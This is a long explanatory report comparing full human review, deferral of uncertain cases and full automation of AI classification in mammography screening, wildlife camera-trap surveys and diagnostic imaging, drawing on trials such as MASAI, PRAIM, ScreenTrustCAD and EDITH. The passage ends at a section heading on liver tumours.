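The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it needs some interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. The table's figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. The difference of 76 matches the 29% increase in detection that Lund University reports, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

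Two randomly chosen groups of equal size should develop about the same number of cancers, so most of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening or later, or would never have caused harm. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity. Finding a cancer one screening earlier may spare a woman harsher treatment, but finding a harmless one only exposes her to treatment she did not need. Lund University describes the additional cancers as mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is more reassuring than a rise in cancers confined to the ducts.

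Keeping a reader on every exam takes roughly 39,000 more readings per 100,000 exams than the approach used in Córdoba. Double reading takes 200,000 readings, the 44% cut in MASAI leaves 112,000, and the 63.6% cut in Córdoba leaves about 73,000. The advantage of keeping the reader is that researchers have counted interval cancers under this method in a randomised trial. However, MASAI compared one radiologist with two and had no group without a radiologist, so it does not show that the remaining reader was necessary.

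Other studies have kept people on every exam in different ways. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, describe a second Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI acted as one of the two readers. The AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with 44% less work. In a Hungarian programme, AI checked exams that double reading had already passed. The extra check found 5% to 13% more cancers with a modest rise in recalls, but it saved no labour because it was added to the two readings.

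### Exams tagged normal but still read

A German study called PRAIM tried the two-threshold scheme that Leibig and colleagues simulated, except that radiologists still read the exams the AI would have cleared. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023, and its results appear in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which made the software.

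The software labelled 56.7% of exams "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and left most of the rest unlabelled. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be unsuspicious, the safety net showed an alert that marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. Because the alert came after the first reading, radiologists had to judge these exams themselves before they saw the AI's result.

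The safety net appeared in 2,233 exams, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077. Those second looks led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers in the AI group. About 38% of the women recalled this way had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in that group. The researchers write that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers. That may overstate the software's contribution, since the other radiologist reading the same exam could have caught some of them.

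The comparison between screening with and without AI is harder to trust, because the researchers did not assign exams to either group. Each radiologist chose, exam by exam, whether to use the AI-supported viewer, and an exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the viewer. Some radiologists used it to get quickly through the exams tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the others, so the exams read without AI included more of the suspicious ones. They switched because the old software could enlarge all four images at once, which the new viewer could not do at first, and because a doubtful exam was easier to discuss if everyone had marked it in the same program.

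The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They estimated how likely each exam was to end up in the AI group, given its pair of readers and whether the software had tagged it normal. They then gave the most weight to exams that could have gone either way. The correction made a large difference:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
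| Cancers found per 1,000, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After correction, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls were 2.5% lower, though the difference in recalls could be chance. Before correction, recalls were 16% higher with AI, so the finding that AI support brought no extra recalls depends on the correction being sound.

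Two checks support PRAIM's detection result. Further adjusting for age, breast density and screening round did not change it, and the same analysis of a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, showed almost none. But statistical adjustment can only correct for recorded influences, and the records would not show whether radiologists sometimes looked at a difficult image before choosing a viewer. Randomisation avoids this problem, so MASAI, a randomised trial, is stronger evidence even though it included less than a quarter as many women. PRAIM's advantage is its variety, with 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five makers.

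PRAIM also leaves more doubt about overdiagnosis. Of the 10 additional cancers per 10,000 women, 6 were confined to the ducts and 4 were invasive, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The researchers had not yet counted interval cancers when they published.

### How closely people look at exams tagged normal

Keeping a person on every case is a safeguard only if that person checks each one carefully. Critics suspect that a radiologist will only glance at an exam the AI has labelled "normal", so the programme pays for very little actual checking.

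PRAIM gives some support to the suspicion that people read exams less carefully when AI has tagged them normal. The median reading time was 16 seconds for exams tagged normal, or four seconds for each of the four images, compared with 30 seconds for exams without a label and 99 seconds for those that set off the safety net. Exams tagged normal are easier, so careful readers would also spend less time on them, which explains some of the difference. The researchers could not time readings done without AI, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from easier exams and how much from less careful reading.

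The cancers found in these exams are a better test of whether the AI's label made readers less watchful. The AI labelled every woman's exam, but radiologists using the old software did not see the label. In the AI group, readers found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the other group, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The lower rate in the AI group is what one would expect if the label did make readers less watchful. However, the AI group sent 5.2% of these exams for discussion with colleagues, compared with 5.1% in the other group, and recalled slightly more of the women. Readers who were barely looking would surely have done both less often. Neither comparison is conclusive, because there were only 45 cancers in all and radiologists chose their own software.

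The researchers then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. Compared with screening without AI, detection would still have been 16.7% higher, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower, instead of 2.5%. Reading those exams led to 1,905 recalls in the AI group and found the 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with seven for the AI group as a whole.

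This weakens the argument for keeping a person on every case. At an average of 39 seconds each, reading these exams once takes about 84 hours of a radiologist's time for each cancer found. But the calculation favours leaving exams unread, because it counts as lost only the cancers that readers found after seeing the label. If the label made them careless, attentive readers would have found more. The rate among readers who did not see the label, one cancer in about 4,300 exams, is probably a better guide to how many cancers a programme would miss if it moved from ordinary double reading to leaving these exams unread.

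The saving would also be smaller than it looks. Clearing the exams tagged normal would remove 56.7% of readings but, at PRAIM's average reading times, only about 43% of reading time. Those averages were 39 seconds for exams tagged normal and 67 seconds for others.

MASAI supports a different answer to the suspicion that radiologists only glance at low-risk exams. Some of its radiologists may have hurried through those exams, but any cancers they missed as a result would already be in the count of interval cancers, which did not rise. A programme can therefore adopt MASAI's method without first proving that its own radiologists are always attentive.

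### Whether people use the AI's advice well

Even an attentive radiologist may make poor use of an AI's opinion. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history made their assessments more accurate. The AI was accurate enough that its predictions should have helped too, but they did not do so consistently.

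Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated it as independent evidence, even though the AI had examined the same image.

An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 50%. The radiologist and the AI both estimate 50% based on that shadow. The probability is still 50%, because the AI has added no new information. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence counts the shadow twice and arrives at 90%.

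Agarwal and colleagues conclude that if radiologists can't learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working alone than to a radiologist with the AI's help. This is an argument for selective prediction and against keeping an AI-assisted person on every case.

In screening studies in Sweden and Germany, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than unassisted radiologists. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Agarwal and colleagues, who asked whether assistance beats the best division of cases between radiologists and AI. Assisted radiologists could do better than unassisted ones but worse than that division. The form of the advice may matter too. PRAIM's radiologists saw an alert only after they had reached a verdict, and only if the software's assessment differed strongly from theirs.

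The radiologists still rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts, just over half. Each rejection either spared a healthy woman a recall or missed a cancer, and the PRAIM researchers plan to find out which by following the women for two to three years. If many of these women had cancer, radiologists in ordinary practice are undervaluing the software, much as those in the experiment did. Hospital clinicians sometimes make the opposite mistake and accept incorrect AI outputs.

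### Who answers for the result

Professional bodies mostly base their case on responsibility. Schiaffino and colleagues, in their recommendations for the European Society of Breast Imaging, describe AI as an optional aid that a radiologist may overrule without giving a reason in the report. They think AI is likely to benefit mammography screening. They do not propose replacing both human readers, but they think AI could at least partly replace one of them, provided that programmes keep monitoring recalls, biopsies and cancers found.

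The society said radiologists should make the final decision because nobody had shown better long-term outcomes with AI. It published the recommendations in August 2025, five months before MASAI's interval cancer results. Those results weaken the society's reasoning about AI as support for radiologists, but radiologists made the final decision in that trial, so it provides little evidence for taking that decision away from them. For tomosynthesis, the society found too little evidence to recommend AI, though it accepts that radiologists may use it while reading.

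Britain's Royal College of Radiologists takes a similar position. Its president, Katharine Halliday, described expert clinical oversight as "essential" in the *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH*, a statement about the English trial described below. Under the college's reporting standards, a named person should verify any content that AI generates, according to the college's own summary. No one does this when software clears an exam without a person reading it. In draft guidance on adding AI to reporting systems, the college also calls for a clear separation between decision support and clinical responsibility.

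Other organisations agree. Three British bodies, including the college, state in the Society of Radiographers' *The AI healthcare ‘revolution’ must be led by expert clinicians* that AI "must enhance, not replace, clinical expertise". The *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) from RANZCR, the Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists, also favours keeping a human in the loop.

These organisations represent people whose work is at stake, but they are not hostile to the technology. The Royal College of Radiologists reported in January 2026 that 69% of British radiology departments already used AI tools and that 78% of members in a quick survey supported AI in their specialty. It also cites a poll in which 80% of the public supported AI in radiology "as long as there is sufficient clinical oversight". Because the question combined support for AI with oversight, the result does not show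 how many people would object to a scan that no person had read, or whether they would change their minds if the alternative was a longer wait.

A named radiologist gives the patient someone to hold to account and the hospital someone who can explain what happened. That accountability means less if the radiologist had 16 seconds and a software label that was nearly always right. The radiologist would then be blamed for mistakes that the software and the pace of work had made likely. A service could instead make the hospital or the manufacturer answerable for exams that software clears. The PRAIM researchers want guidelines that define when AI-supported reading may replace double reading and cover the legal implications, which suggests that the law is not yet ready for either arrangement.

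The argument about unexpected findings is stronger for images that show more of the body. Under a draft standard from the Royal College of Radiologists, people who report scans should review any other visible organs as well as the one the doctor asked about. On a chest X-ray, those could include the ribs, the spine and the upper abdomen, and software trained to look for lung disease might miss a fracture. A mammogram shows little besides the breast, so there are fewer unexpected findings to miss.

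### The trial under way in England

England is now testing AI support on a much larger scale, again with a person on every exam. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began recruiting at Cambridge in November 2026. It should eventually include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* had announced that recruitment would start in April, with five AI products. Four companies are now taking part, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman.

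The trial's design appears in ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), an entry in a public register of trials. Each centre uses one AI product, chosen at random. The researchers randomise by clinic day, so all the women who attend on a given day have their exams read in the same way, unless they opt out:

- On some days, two people read each exam, as now.
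- On others, one person reads it and the AI takes the place of the second reader, looking for cancers the person missed.
- On the remaining days, the AI goes first. One person reads the exams it rates low and two read those it rates high, all of them knowing the rating.

If the readers disagree, one or more further experts decide. Exams that the AI rates very high always go to these experts. Women whose images the software cannot read, for example because of breast implants, have the usual two readers but stay in their assigned group for the analysis, so the results will reflect how the scheme works for everyone who attends.

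For each use of AI, the researchers will check whether it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women with no more than two additional recalls per 1,000. In Córdoba, the AI strategy found one more cancer per 1,000 but recalled seven more women, so it would have exceeded the recall limit. PRAIM's corrected figures would meet both criteria. The New Statesman reports that Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of EDITH's two leaders, said researchers must make sure AI does not cause unnecessary recalls and want to avoid overdiagnosing mild disease.

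The first results will come before all the interval cancers have been counted. English women attend screening every three years, a year longer than the follow-up in MASAI, so a missed cancer has more time to grow. If recruitment ends in November 2028 as planned, the last women to join will complete their three years in late 2031.

EDITH will also record how radiologists behave, including how long they spend reading and how many exams they read in one batch. That could show whether people do hurry through exams they know the AI has rated low. But at least one person reads every exam in all three of the trial's arrangements, so even if the trial succeeds completely, the NHS won't learn from it whether it could do without that reader. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

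### Supervising the wildlife labels

Huebner and colleagues argue for human supervision in wildlife research. In their test on Serengeti photographs, adding volunteers cut the software's error rate by three-quarters. Their argument depends on accuracy, especially for rare animals, because wildlife research has no patients to whom someone must answer for a wrong label.

Software can mislabel most photographs of a rare animal even when its labels are very accurate overall. Suppose a survey has 5,000 photographs of lions and 100 of caracals, and the software labels 83 of the caracals as lions, which is close to the error rate that Huebner and colleagues found. If it labels every lion correctly, only 83 of its 5,083 "lion" labels are wrong, or 1.6%. An ecologist who checked 100 of those labels at random would find one or two mistakes on average and would probably be satisfied. Yet the errors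 would remove 83% of the records from a study of caracals, though they would barely affect a study of lions.

If the software labels caracals as "lion" with high confidence, a random check of modest size will not recover those records. Someone has to look at every photograph labelled "lion", including those with high scores. Huebner and colleagues are right to that extent, because a confidence threshold would miss these errors.

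A wildlife survey doesn't necessarily need a person to look at every photograph. If software mistakes caracals for lions, that is no reason to recheck the wildebeest, since they are far more numerous and volunteers label them only slightly better than the software does. A project that knows which species its software confuses can have people check all the photographs with those labels and no others. To find those confusions, it needs enough expert-labelled photographs of the rare species. Until it has them, having people look at everything is safer. Wildlife projects can also return to software-sorted photographs years later if a new question or a better model comes along, but a woman with cancer whose scan no one reads cannot wait that long.

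## The case for automating the uncertain cases too

Handing uncertain cases to people makes sense only while people do better on them than the AI would, and that advantage shrinks as models improve. Suppose people label 92% of deferred photographs correctly. If the AI would label 83% correctly, people have to review about 11 photographs for each additional correct label, but that number rises to 50 if a newer model would label 90% correctly. The advantage may be smaller still because people and models tend to fail on the same images. It had already nearly disappeared for two of the five tuberculosis programs tested in Dhaka.

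When a model improves, a service can lower the threshold so that people see only the cases where they still help. If models keep improving, though, the deferral rate falls towards zero.

Ecologists have a separate argument for automating the uncertain cases. They want to know where a species lives and seldom need to know what is in any one photograph. They draw on hundreds of photographs to find out, so their answer may be right even if many of the labels are wrong.

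### How a survey survives wrong labels

The usual measure is occupancy, the probability that a species lives at a given site. An animal can live near a camera for weeks without walking past it, so a lack of photographs does not prove that the species is absent. Ecologists therefore divide a survey into short periods, such as weeks, and note whether each camera recorded the species in each period. An occupancy model uses the pattern of detections to estimate how often cameras miss a species that is present, and corrects for those misses.

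The same correction also accounts for many of the software's misses. In a hypothetical example, a camera photographs the local lynx in 40% of weeks, so the chance of ten weeks without a lynx photo is 0.6%. If the software overlooks the lynx in a fifth of the weeks when it is photographed, the weekly detection rate drops to 32%, but the chance of ten weeks without a detection is only 2.1%.

False records do more damage. If the software reports a lynx by mistake in 1% of weeks, nearly 10% of the cameras in places without lynx will have at least one false record after ten weeks. A standard occupancy model treats each false record as proof that a lynx was there. According to *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data*, such errors inflate estimates of occupancy and can distort conclusions about which habitats a species prefers.

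### Three surveys without a human label

In 2026, Daniel Thornton of Washington State University and colleagues there and at Google published a large test of this idea in the *Journal of Applied Ecology*. They used photographs from Washington state, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala. AcademicJobs' *WSU's AI Revolution*, a summary on a careers website, gives the approximate size of each survey:

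| Area | Photographs | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Washington state | 1.8 million | 638 |
| Glacier National Park | 1.7 million | 263 |
| Maya Biosphere Reserve | 280,000 | 326 |

MegaDetector found the animals in the photographs and SpeciesNet identified them. Other software ruled out species that do not live in the area, reconciled the labels of photographs taken in quick succession, and used a broader group when the species was unclear. The researchers tried confidence thresholds of 50%, 85% and 95%. They then built occupancy models for mammals heavier than a kilogram, once from these labels, which nobody had checked, and once from experts' labels for the same photographs.

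In Washington State Magazine's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days*, Dan Morris of Google, a co-author who helped create SpeciesNet, says the key question was whether ecologists would draw the same conclusions, not whether "the AI got every image right." The magazine reports that the two sets of models agreed in roughly 85–90% of cases on measures such as where animals live and which features of the environment affect them.

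AcademicJobs reports that the agreement held even though the software misidentified about 20% of the animals. Estimates of occupancy, on a scale of 0 to 1, differed by an average of 0.03 to 0.07. The models also agreed 83% to 97% of the time on the direction of an effect, such as whether a species becomes more or less common at higher elevations. The researchers say in The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026) that the general-purpose classifier and simple processing steps should make the method usable in many other places.

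Automation also saves time. Thornton's team usually waits six or seven months, and sometimes a year, to start its analysis while undergraduates label the data and a graduate student checks their labels. The automated version takes a few days.

The results differed most for rare species and similar-looking species. AcademicJobs cites as examples margays (small spotted cats), bobcats and lynx, and domestic goats that the software mistook for mountain goats. The study also covered only a small subset of the species that cameras can record. Without the expert labels, a park manager would not have known which 10–15% of the results to distrust.

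But experts' labels are an imperfect standard for these animals. *Linking camera‐trap data to taxonomy* cites research in which experts disagreed over photographs of lynx and bobcats. In another study it cites, experts correctly identified only 44.5% of small and medium-sized mammals where similar species lived in the same area. Deferring such photographs to an ordinary ecologist might not resolve much of the uncertainty.

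The pipeline did not decide all the uncertain cases. A photograph that can only be labelled "cat family" adds nothing to a model of where lynx live, so the survey effectively discards it. Ecologists can do without such photographs because they have so many others.

### Central African forests in 2021

Five years earlier, ecologists used software mostly for a first pass and checked its labels before analysing them. In *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data*, Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues (2021) tested whether ecologists could skip the check. They trained a network on 347,120 photographs to recognise 26 kinds of forest mammals and birds, then ran it on 23,868 photographs from 227 new camera locations in Gabon. The network's first choice was right 77.6% of the time.

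The researchers compared three kinds of results with those from an expert's labels: the number of species at each camera, the times of day when four priority species were active, and the occupancy of those species. They repeated each comparison after discarding labels below various confidence thresholds.

Once the researchers discarded labels with less than 70% confidence, about a quarter of the total, the activity patterns of all four species matched the expert's. But as the threshold rose, the number of species per camera fell further below the expert's count. A species that passes a camera only once may appear in a single photograph with a doubtful label, and discarding that label removes the species from the camera's list.

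The researchers compared the two sets of occupancy estimates camera by camera using R², which is 1 when one set perfectly predicts the other. With a 90% threshold, R² was 0.91 for leopards and 0.82 for both golden cats and forest elephants. It was 0.10 for chimpanzees, so the software's map of them was practically useless. Whytock and colleagues suspect that the software missed many chimpanzees. False records probably contributed too, because about one in six "chimpanzee" labels was wrong even above the 70% threshold.

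Whytock and colleagues judged that hand-labelling the photographs their software was unsure about would have improved only one of their results, the estimate of chimpanzee occupancy. A person would have had to label thousands of photographs for that one improvement.

But the test could not cover the rarest animals. The researchers had hoped to include gorillas, but only seven of the 227 cameras recorded them more than five times, which was too few to fit a model to either set of labels. The researchers recommend using automatic labels for clearly defined questions and regularly checking a sample of them.

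### Putting the error rate into the model

Instead of asking people to correct doubtful labels, ecologists can measure how often the software is wrong and let the occupancy model allow for it. Suppose a test on expert-labelled photographs shows that, over a season, the software records leopards at 90% of the cameras where they live and, by mistake, at 10% of the cameras where they do not. In a new survey it records them at 34 of 100 cameras. If leopards live at N of those cameras, then

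0.9N + 0.1(100 − N) = 34

and N is 30. The model has removed the excess without anyone looking at a doubtful photograph. Real models do this week by week and estimate the uncertainty in the answer as well, but the principle is the same.

The estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. If the software falsely records leopards at 20% of leopard-free cameras in the new area, because of a different background or an unfamiliar spotted cat, the same 34 records mean that leopards live at 20 cameras, not 30. These errors matter most for rare species. Twelve records would imply two or three occupied cameras at a false-record rate of 10%, but none at 12%. So people still have to label photographs from each new area, but they label a sample to measure the errors instead of every photograph with an uncertain prediction.

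Newer methods put the confidence scores into the model, so that a label at 95% counts for more than one at 60%. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) combines such a model with expert review of selected samples. For camera traps, experts could look at only the highest-scoring photograph from each camera and day. After 100 reviews, this had cut the number of photographs they viewed 64-fold compared with reviewing whole days, and it lowered the final agreement on what drives occupancy by just 2.2 percentage points. Some high-scoring photographs did show the species even though people had originally labelled them as lacking it. Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues (2025) point out in *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates* that researchers have rarely compared the statistical methods, so ecologists have little guidance on which to choose.

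### Checking the confident labels instead

If people review only some of a survey's photographs, deferral would give them the ones the AI is least certain about. In *Which camera-trap images to review?*, Tabak (2026) simulated this and several other ways of choosing photographs, using four fully labelled surveys from the United States, South Africa and Malawi. Starting with the photographs the AI was least certain about did little better than picking at random.

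An occupancy model needs only a record of whether a species appeared at a site in a given week, and one clear photograph is enough to show that it did. A person who identifies a blurred impala adds nothing to that record if the same camera took a clear picture of an impala that week.

Tabak's own procedure begins with two captures from every camera, which show roughly which species are present. A person then checks the photograph the software is most confident about for each unconfirmed combination of species, site and week. The software retrains after each round, and the review stops when further checks confirm few new records. By then people had looked at 15% to 27% of the images, and occupancy estimates differed from those of a full review by an average of 0.04 or less.

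SpeciesNet's labels alone gave average errors of 0.06 to 0.12 where the model could recognize the local animals and 0.24 in Malawi. They also missed Canada lynx and nyala, a southern African antelope. Tabak's results are therefore evidence against both full automation and deferral. People improved the estimates considerably, but mostly by confirming labels they would never have seen under a deferral scheme.

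### One AI against two radiologists

The closest medical study to this test is ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. It also measured how the AI would have done alone. AuntMinnie reports that 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 had mammograms at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022, and screening found 269 cancers.

| Who read the exams | Cancers found |
|---|---|
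| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The AI alone met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. It would also have reduced recalls by 47% and false positives from 1,382 to 768 per 100,000 women. If the only goal were to match double reading on these totals, a programme would not need to defer any exams.

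The three readers found 269 cancers between them. The AI found 246 of these and the two radiologists found 250, four more. The AI therefore missed 23 cancers that the radiologists caught, but it caught 19 that both radiologists missed. Switching from two radiologists to AI would have helped 19 women and harmed 23 others, assuming that all of them benefited from early detection.

One radiologist working with the AI would have caught 15 of those 23. Deferral could have caught the same 15 with fewer readings only if the AI was unsure about them and passed them to the radiologist along with other doubtful exams. If the AI was confident that they were normal, a radiologist would have had to read every exam to find them. The totals do not show how confident the AI was, so they do not show who should read the hard mammograms.

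As in Córdoba, the count leaves out any cancer that every reader missed. Radiologists also read every exam alongside the AI, so the study did not show what happens when a programme relies on the AI's decisions.

### Very hard diagnoses

Microsoft's research on diagnosis casts doubt on the usual assumption behind deferral schemes that people are most valuable in difficult cases. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the possible diagnoses. Microsoft AI presented the system in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and a paper appeared in *Science* on 22 October.

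MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to the Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Physicians were right in 36% of cases with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The AI's lead was therefore larger on the harder set, at 47 percentage points over physicians who could look things up, compared with 33 on the emergency cases.

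These physicians were generalists, and 박 relays the objection that specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle such cases. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticized an earlier version of the study, announced in 2025, partly because the physicians could not consult textbooks or colleagues. Allowing references answers part of that criticism. It raised the physicians' score by 14 points, but they remained far behind the AI system. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients.

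The results are a good reason not to send a case to a generalist just because doctors would find it hard. They are weaker evidence about deferral, which passes on the cases that are hard for the AI. MAI-DxO got 17% of the *New England Journal* cases wrong. If it could have recognised exactly those cases and passed them to generalists who solved 36% of them, the combined score would have been 89%. So an AI that is far better than people on average could still benefit from their help.

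### Errors that do not average out

Those who want people to keep reviewing the uncertain cases reply that averages hide failures on particular species, such as the lynx and nyala that SpeciesNet missed. Santoro, Gutiérrez‐Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, found that errors on rare or nocturnal animals can substantially bias occupancy models. According to *Is conservation AI ready?*, a classifier's tendency to mislabel unfamiliar animals as familiar species matters most in surveys meant to find out which species live in a place.

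Some conclusions are also much more sensitive to errors than occupancy is. To estimate how many snow leopards live in an area, researchers tell individuals apart by their coats and count how often they see the same ones again. *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation* describes how a misidentified leopard can enter the data as a "ghost", an animal that does not exist. Suppose two surveys each identify 20 leopards, and 10 of them appear in both. The simplest estimate of the population is 20 × 20 ÷ 10, or 40. If someone fails to recognise two of those ten in the second survey, the estimate rises to 20 × 20 ÷ 8, or 50. Mistakes of this kind all push the estimate upwards, so more photographs will not cancel them out.

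For these reasons, even developers of automatic tools often want people to stay involved. The team behind DeepForestVision, a newer classifier, recommends letting software do most of the work while people verify rare or high-stakes records (*Turning camera-trap overload into actionable wildlife monitoring in African rainforests*, The Applied Ecologist, 2026).

The objection is stronger in medicine because the result that matters is each patient's own. In the leopard example, the corrected estimate of 30 cameras was right even though seven of the 34 records were false and the software had missed three cameras where leopards lived. The ecologist did not need to know which cameras the software had got wrong. A screening programme could use similar arithmetic to estimate roughly how many cancers its software had missed, but not to identify the women who had them. A hospital also cannot leave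 out patients whose results are uncertain, as a survey can with doubtful photographs.

Human readers also make errors that do not average out. Both Swedish radiologists missed the cancers of 19 women, for example. The reply therefore cannot show that a person should decide every uncertain case. It has force because a low confidence score is a warning. If the software clears a woman's mammogram despite that warning and she has cancer, the programme ignored a reason to look again.

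When an AI is unsure about an image, the patient could have a better test instead of a radiologist reading the same image again. In tuberculosis screening, a doubtful X-ray could lead straight to the laboratory test that would confirm or rule out the disease. The ScreenTrustCAD researchers are now studying whether AI can identify the women who need an MRI scan after a normal mammogram, according to AuntMinnie. A better test gives new information about the patient, which a second opinion on an ambiguous image cannot do, but it costs more and some tests carry risks.

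## Whether the AI is right when it is confident

Deferral catches an error only if the AI gives the wrong prediction a low confidence score. If the score is high, the AI decides the case and nobody checks it. The 11 known cancers in the exams that software cleared in Córdoba were errors of this kind. Supporters of selective prediction expect such errors to be rare. Critics reply that they may be rare only on images like those the software learned from, and that images from a new hospital or forest are different.

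Three medical studies from 2026 give each side some support. In all three, accuracy rose when the least confident predictions were removed, but the reliability of the remaining predictions depended on how closely the test images resembled the training images.

### Brain scans from a familiar collection

Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, tested a model that sorts MRI images into three types of tumour and "no tumour". The 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images came from one public collection, and the model got 34 of the test images wrong. Alshamlan's rule withheld a prediction when the model's top score was below 0.6 or its scores were spread widely over the four answers. It withheld 18 predictions, 12 of them wrong. Withholding 1.8% of predictions removed 35.3% of the errors and cut the error rate from 3.4% to 2.2%.

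That is an efficient use of 18 withheld predictions, since even a perfect rule could have removed only 18 errors. But 22 errors, nearly two-thirds of the total, scored high enough to pass. A stricter threshold might have caught more of them, but Alshamlan did not keep the individual scores, so nobody can calculate how many correct predictions it would also have withheld. The collection does not record which images belong to the same patient, so some patients may appear in both the training and the test images, which would make the test easier.

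Most of these errors would matter less if the software were only allowed to give all-clears, because in 33 of the 34 the model confused one type of tumour with another. It labelled 141 images "no tumour" and was wrong about one of them.

### Endoscopy images at a new resolution

Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, tested software on photographs of the digestive tract, some normal and some showing polyps, inflammation or other disease. When they divided the photographs at random into training and test sets, the software was about 97% accurate, and it made no errors on the quarter of the test images where its confidence was highest. To make the test harder, they then retrained the software on 837 images of one size in pixels and tested it on 5,909 images of other sizes.

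Accuracy fell to 68.3%. Deferring half of the images raised accuracy on the rest to 77.5%, and deferring three-quarters raised it to 85.2%. But even with three-quarters deferred, sensitivity was only 61.1%, so the software missed nearly four in ten of the abnormal images that were not deferred. The counts below are approximate and calculated from the study's rates. The last column shows the counts expected for a quarter of the images picked without regard to confidence.

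| | All 5,909 images | The 1,477 most confident | 1,477 picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal images found | 1,140 | 321 | 285 |
| Abnormal images missed | 1,330 | 204 | 332 |
| Normal images flagged by mistake | 530 | 14 | 133 |
| Normal images correctly passed | 2,910 | 938 | 727 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 85% | 68% |

(Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues give the sensitivity on all images as 46.1% in one place and 41.7% in another. The table uses the higher figure.)

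Deferral removed nearly all the false alarms but less than two-fifths of the errors in which disease was missed. Of the 218 errors that remained, 204 were missed disease. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so it can rise steeply while missed disease, the more dangerous kind, stays common.

The counts look even worse for a service that wants to use the software to rule out disease. Of the 1,142 images the software confidently labelled normal, 18% showed disease. Its confident "abnormal" labels were right 96% of the time, but a doctor would see those patients anyway. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that withholding doubtful answers "reliably triages confident-normal cases", but an 18% error rate among those cases doesn't support that.

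Accuracy is even more misleading in screening, where disease is rare. If the software kept the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where 1% of images are abnormal, it would be right on 98% of the images it decided but miss 39% of the disease.

The study was a stress test, and 837 images is a small training set for medical software, so a commercial product should do better. The size of the training set may explain part of the drop, and images of different sizes may also differ in the equipment used or the diseases they show. But the study does show that good results on familiar images can't be used to foresee a drop on unfamiliar ones. Among the quarter of predictions it was most confident about, the same method went from no errors on familiar images to about one in seven on unfamiliar ones.

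Recalibration would not have solved the problem. The researchers used some of the new images and their correct answers to adjust the scores, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17 percentage points to about 4. But their preferred method, temperature scaling, keeps the images in the same order of confidence, so the most confident quarter would contain the same 204 misses. The adjustment would help a service that had fixed its threshold at a score such as 95%. Fewer images would pass, so fewer errors would go undetected, but staff would have much more work.

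### Liver tumours too small for the software

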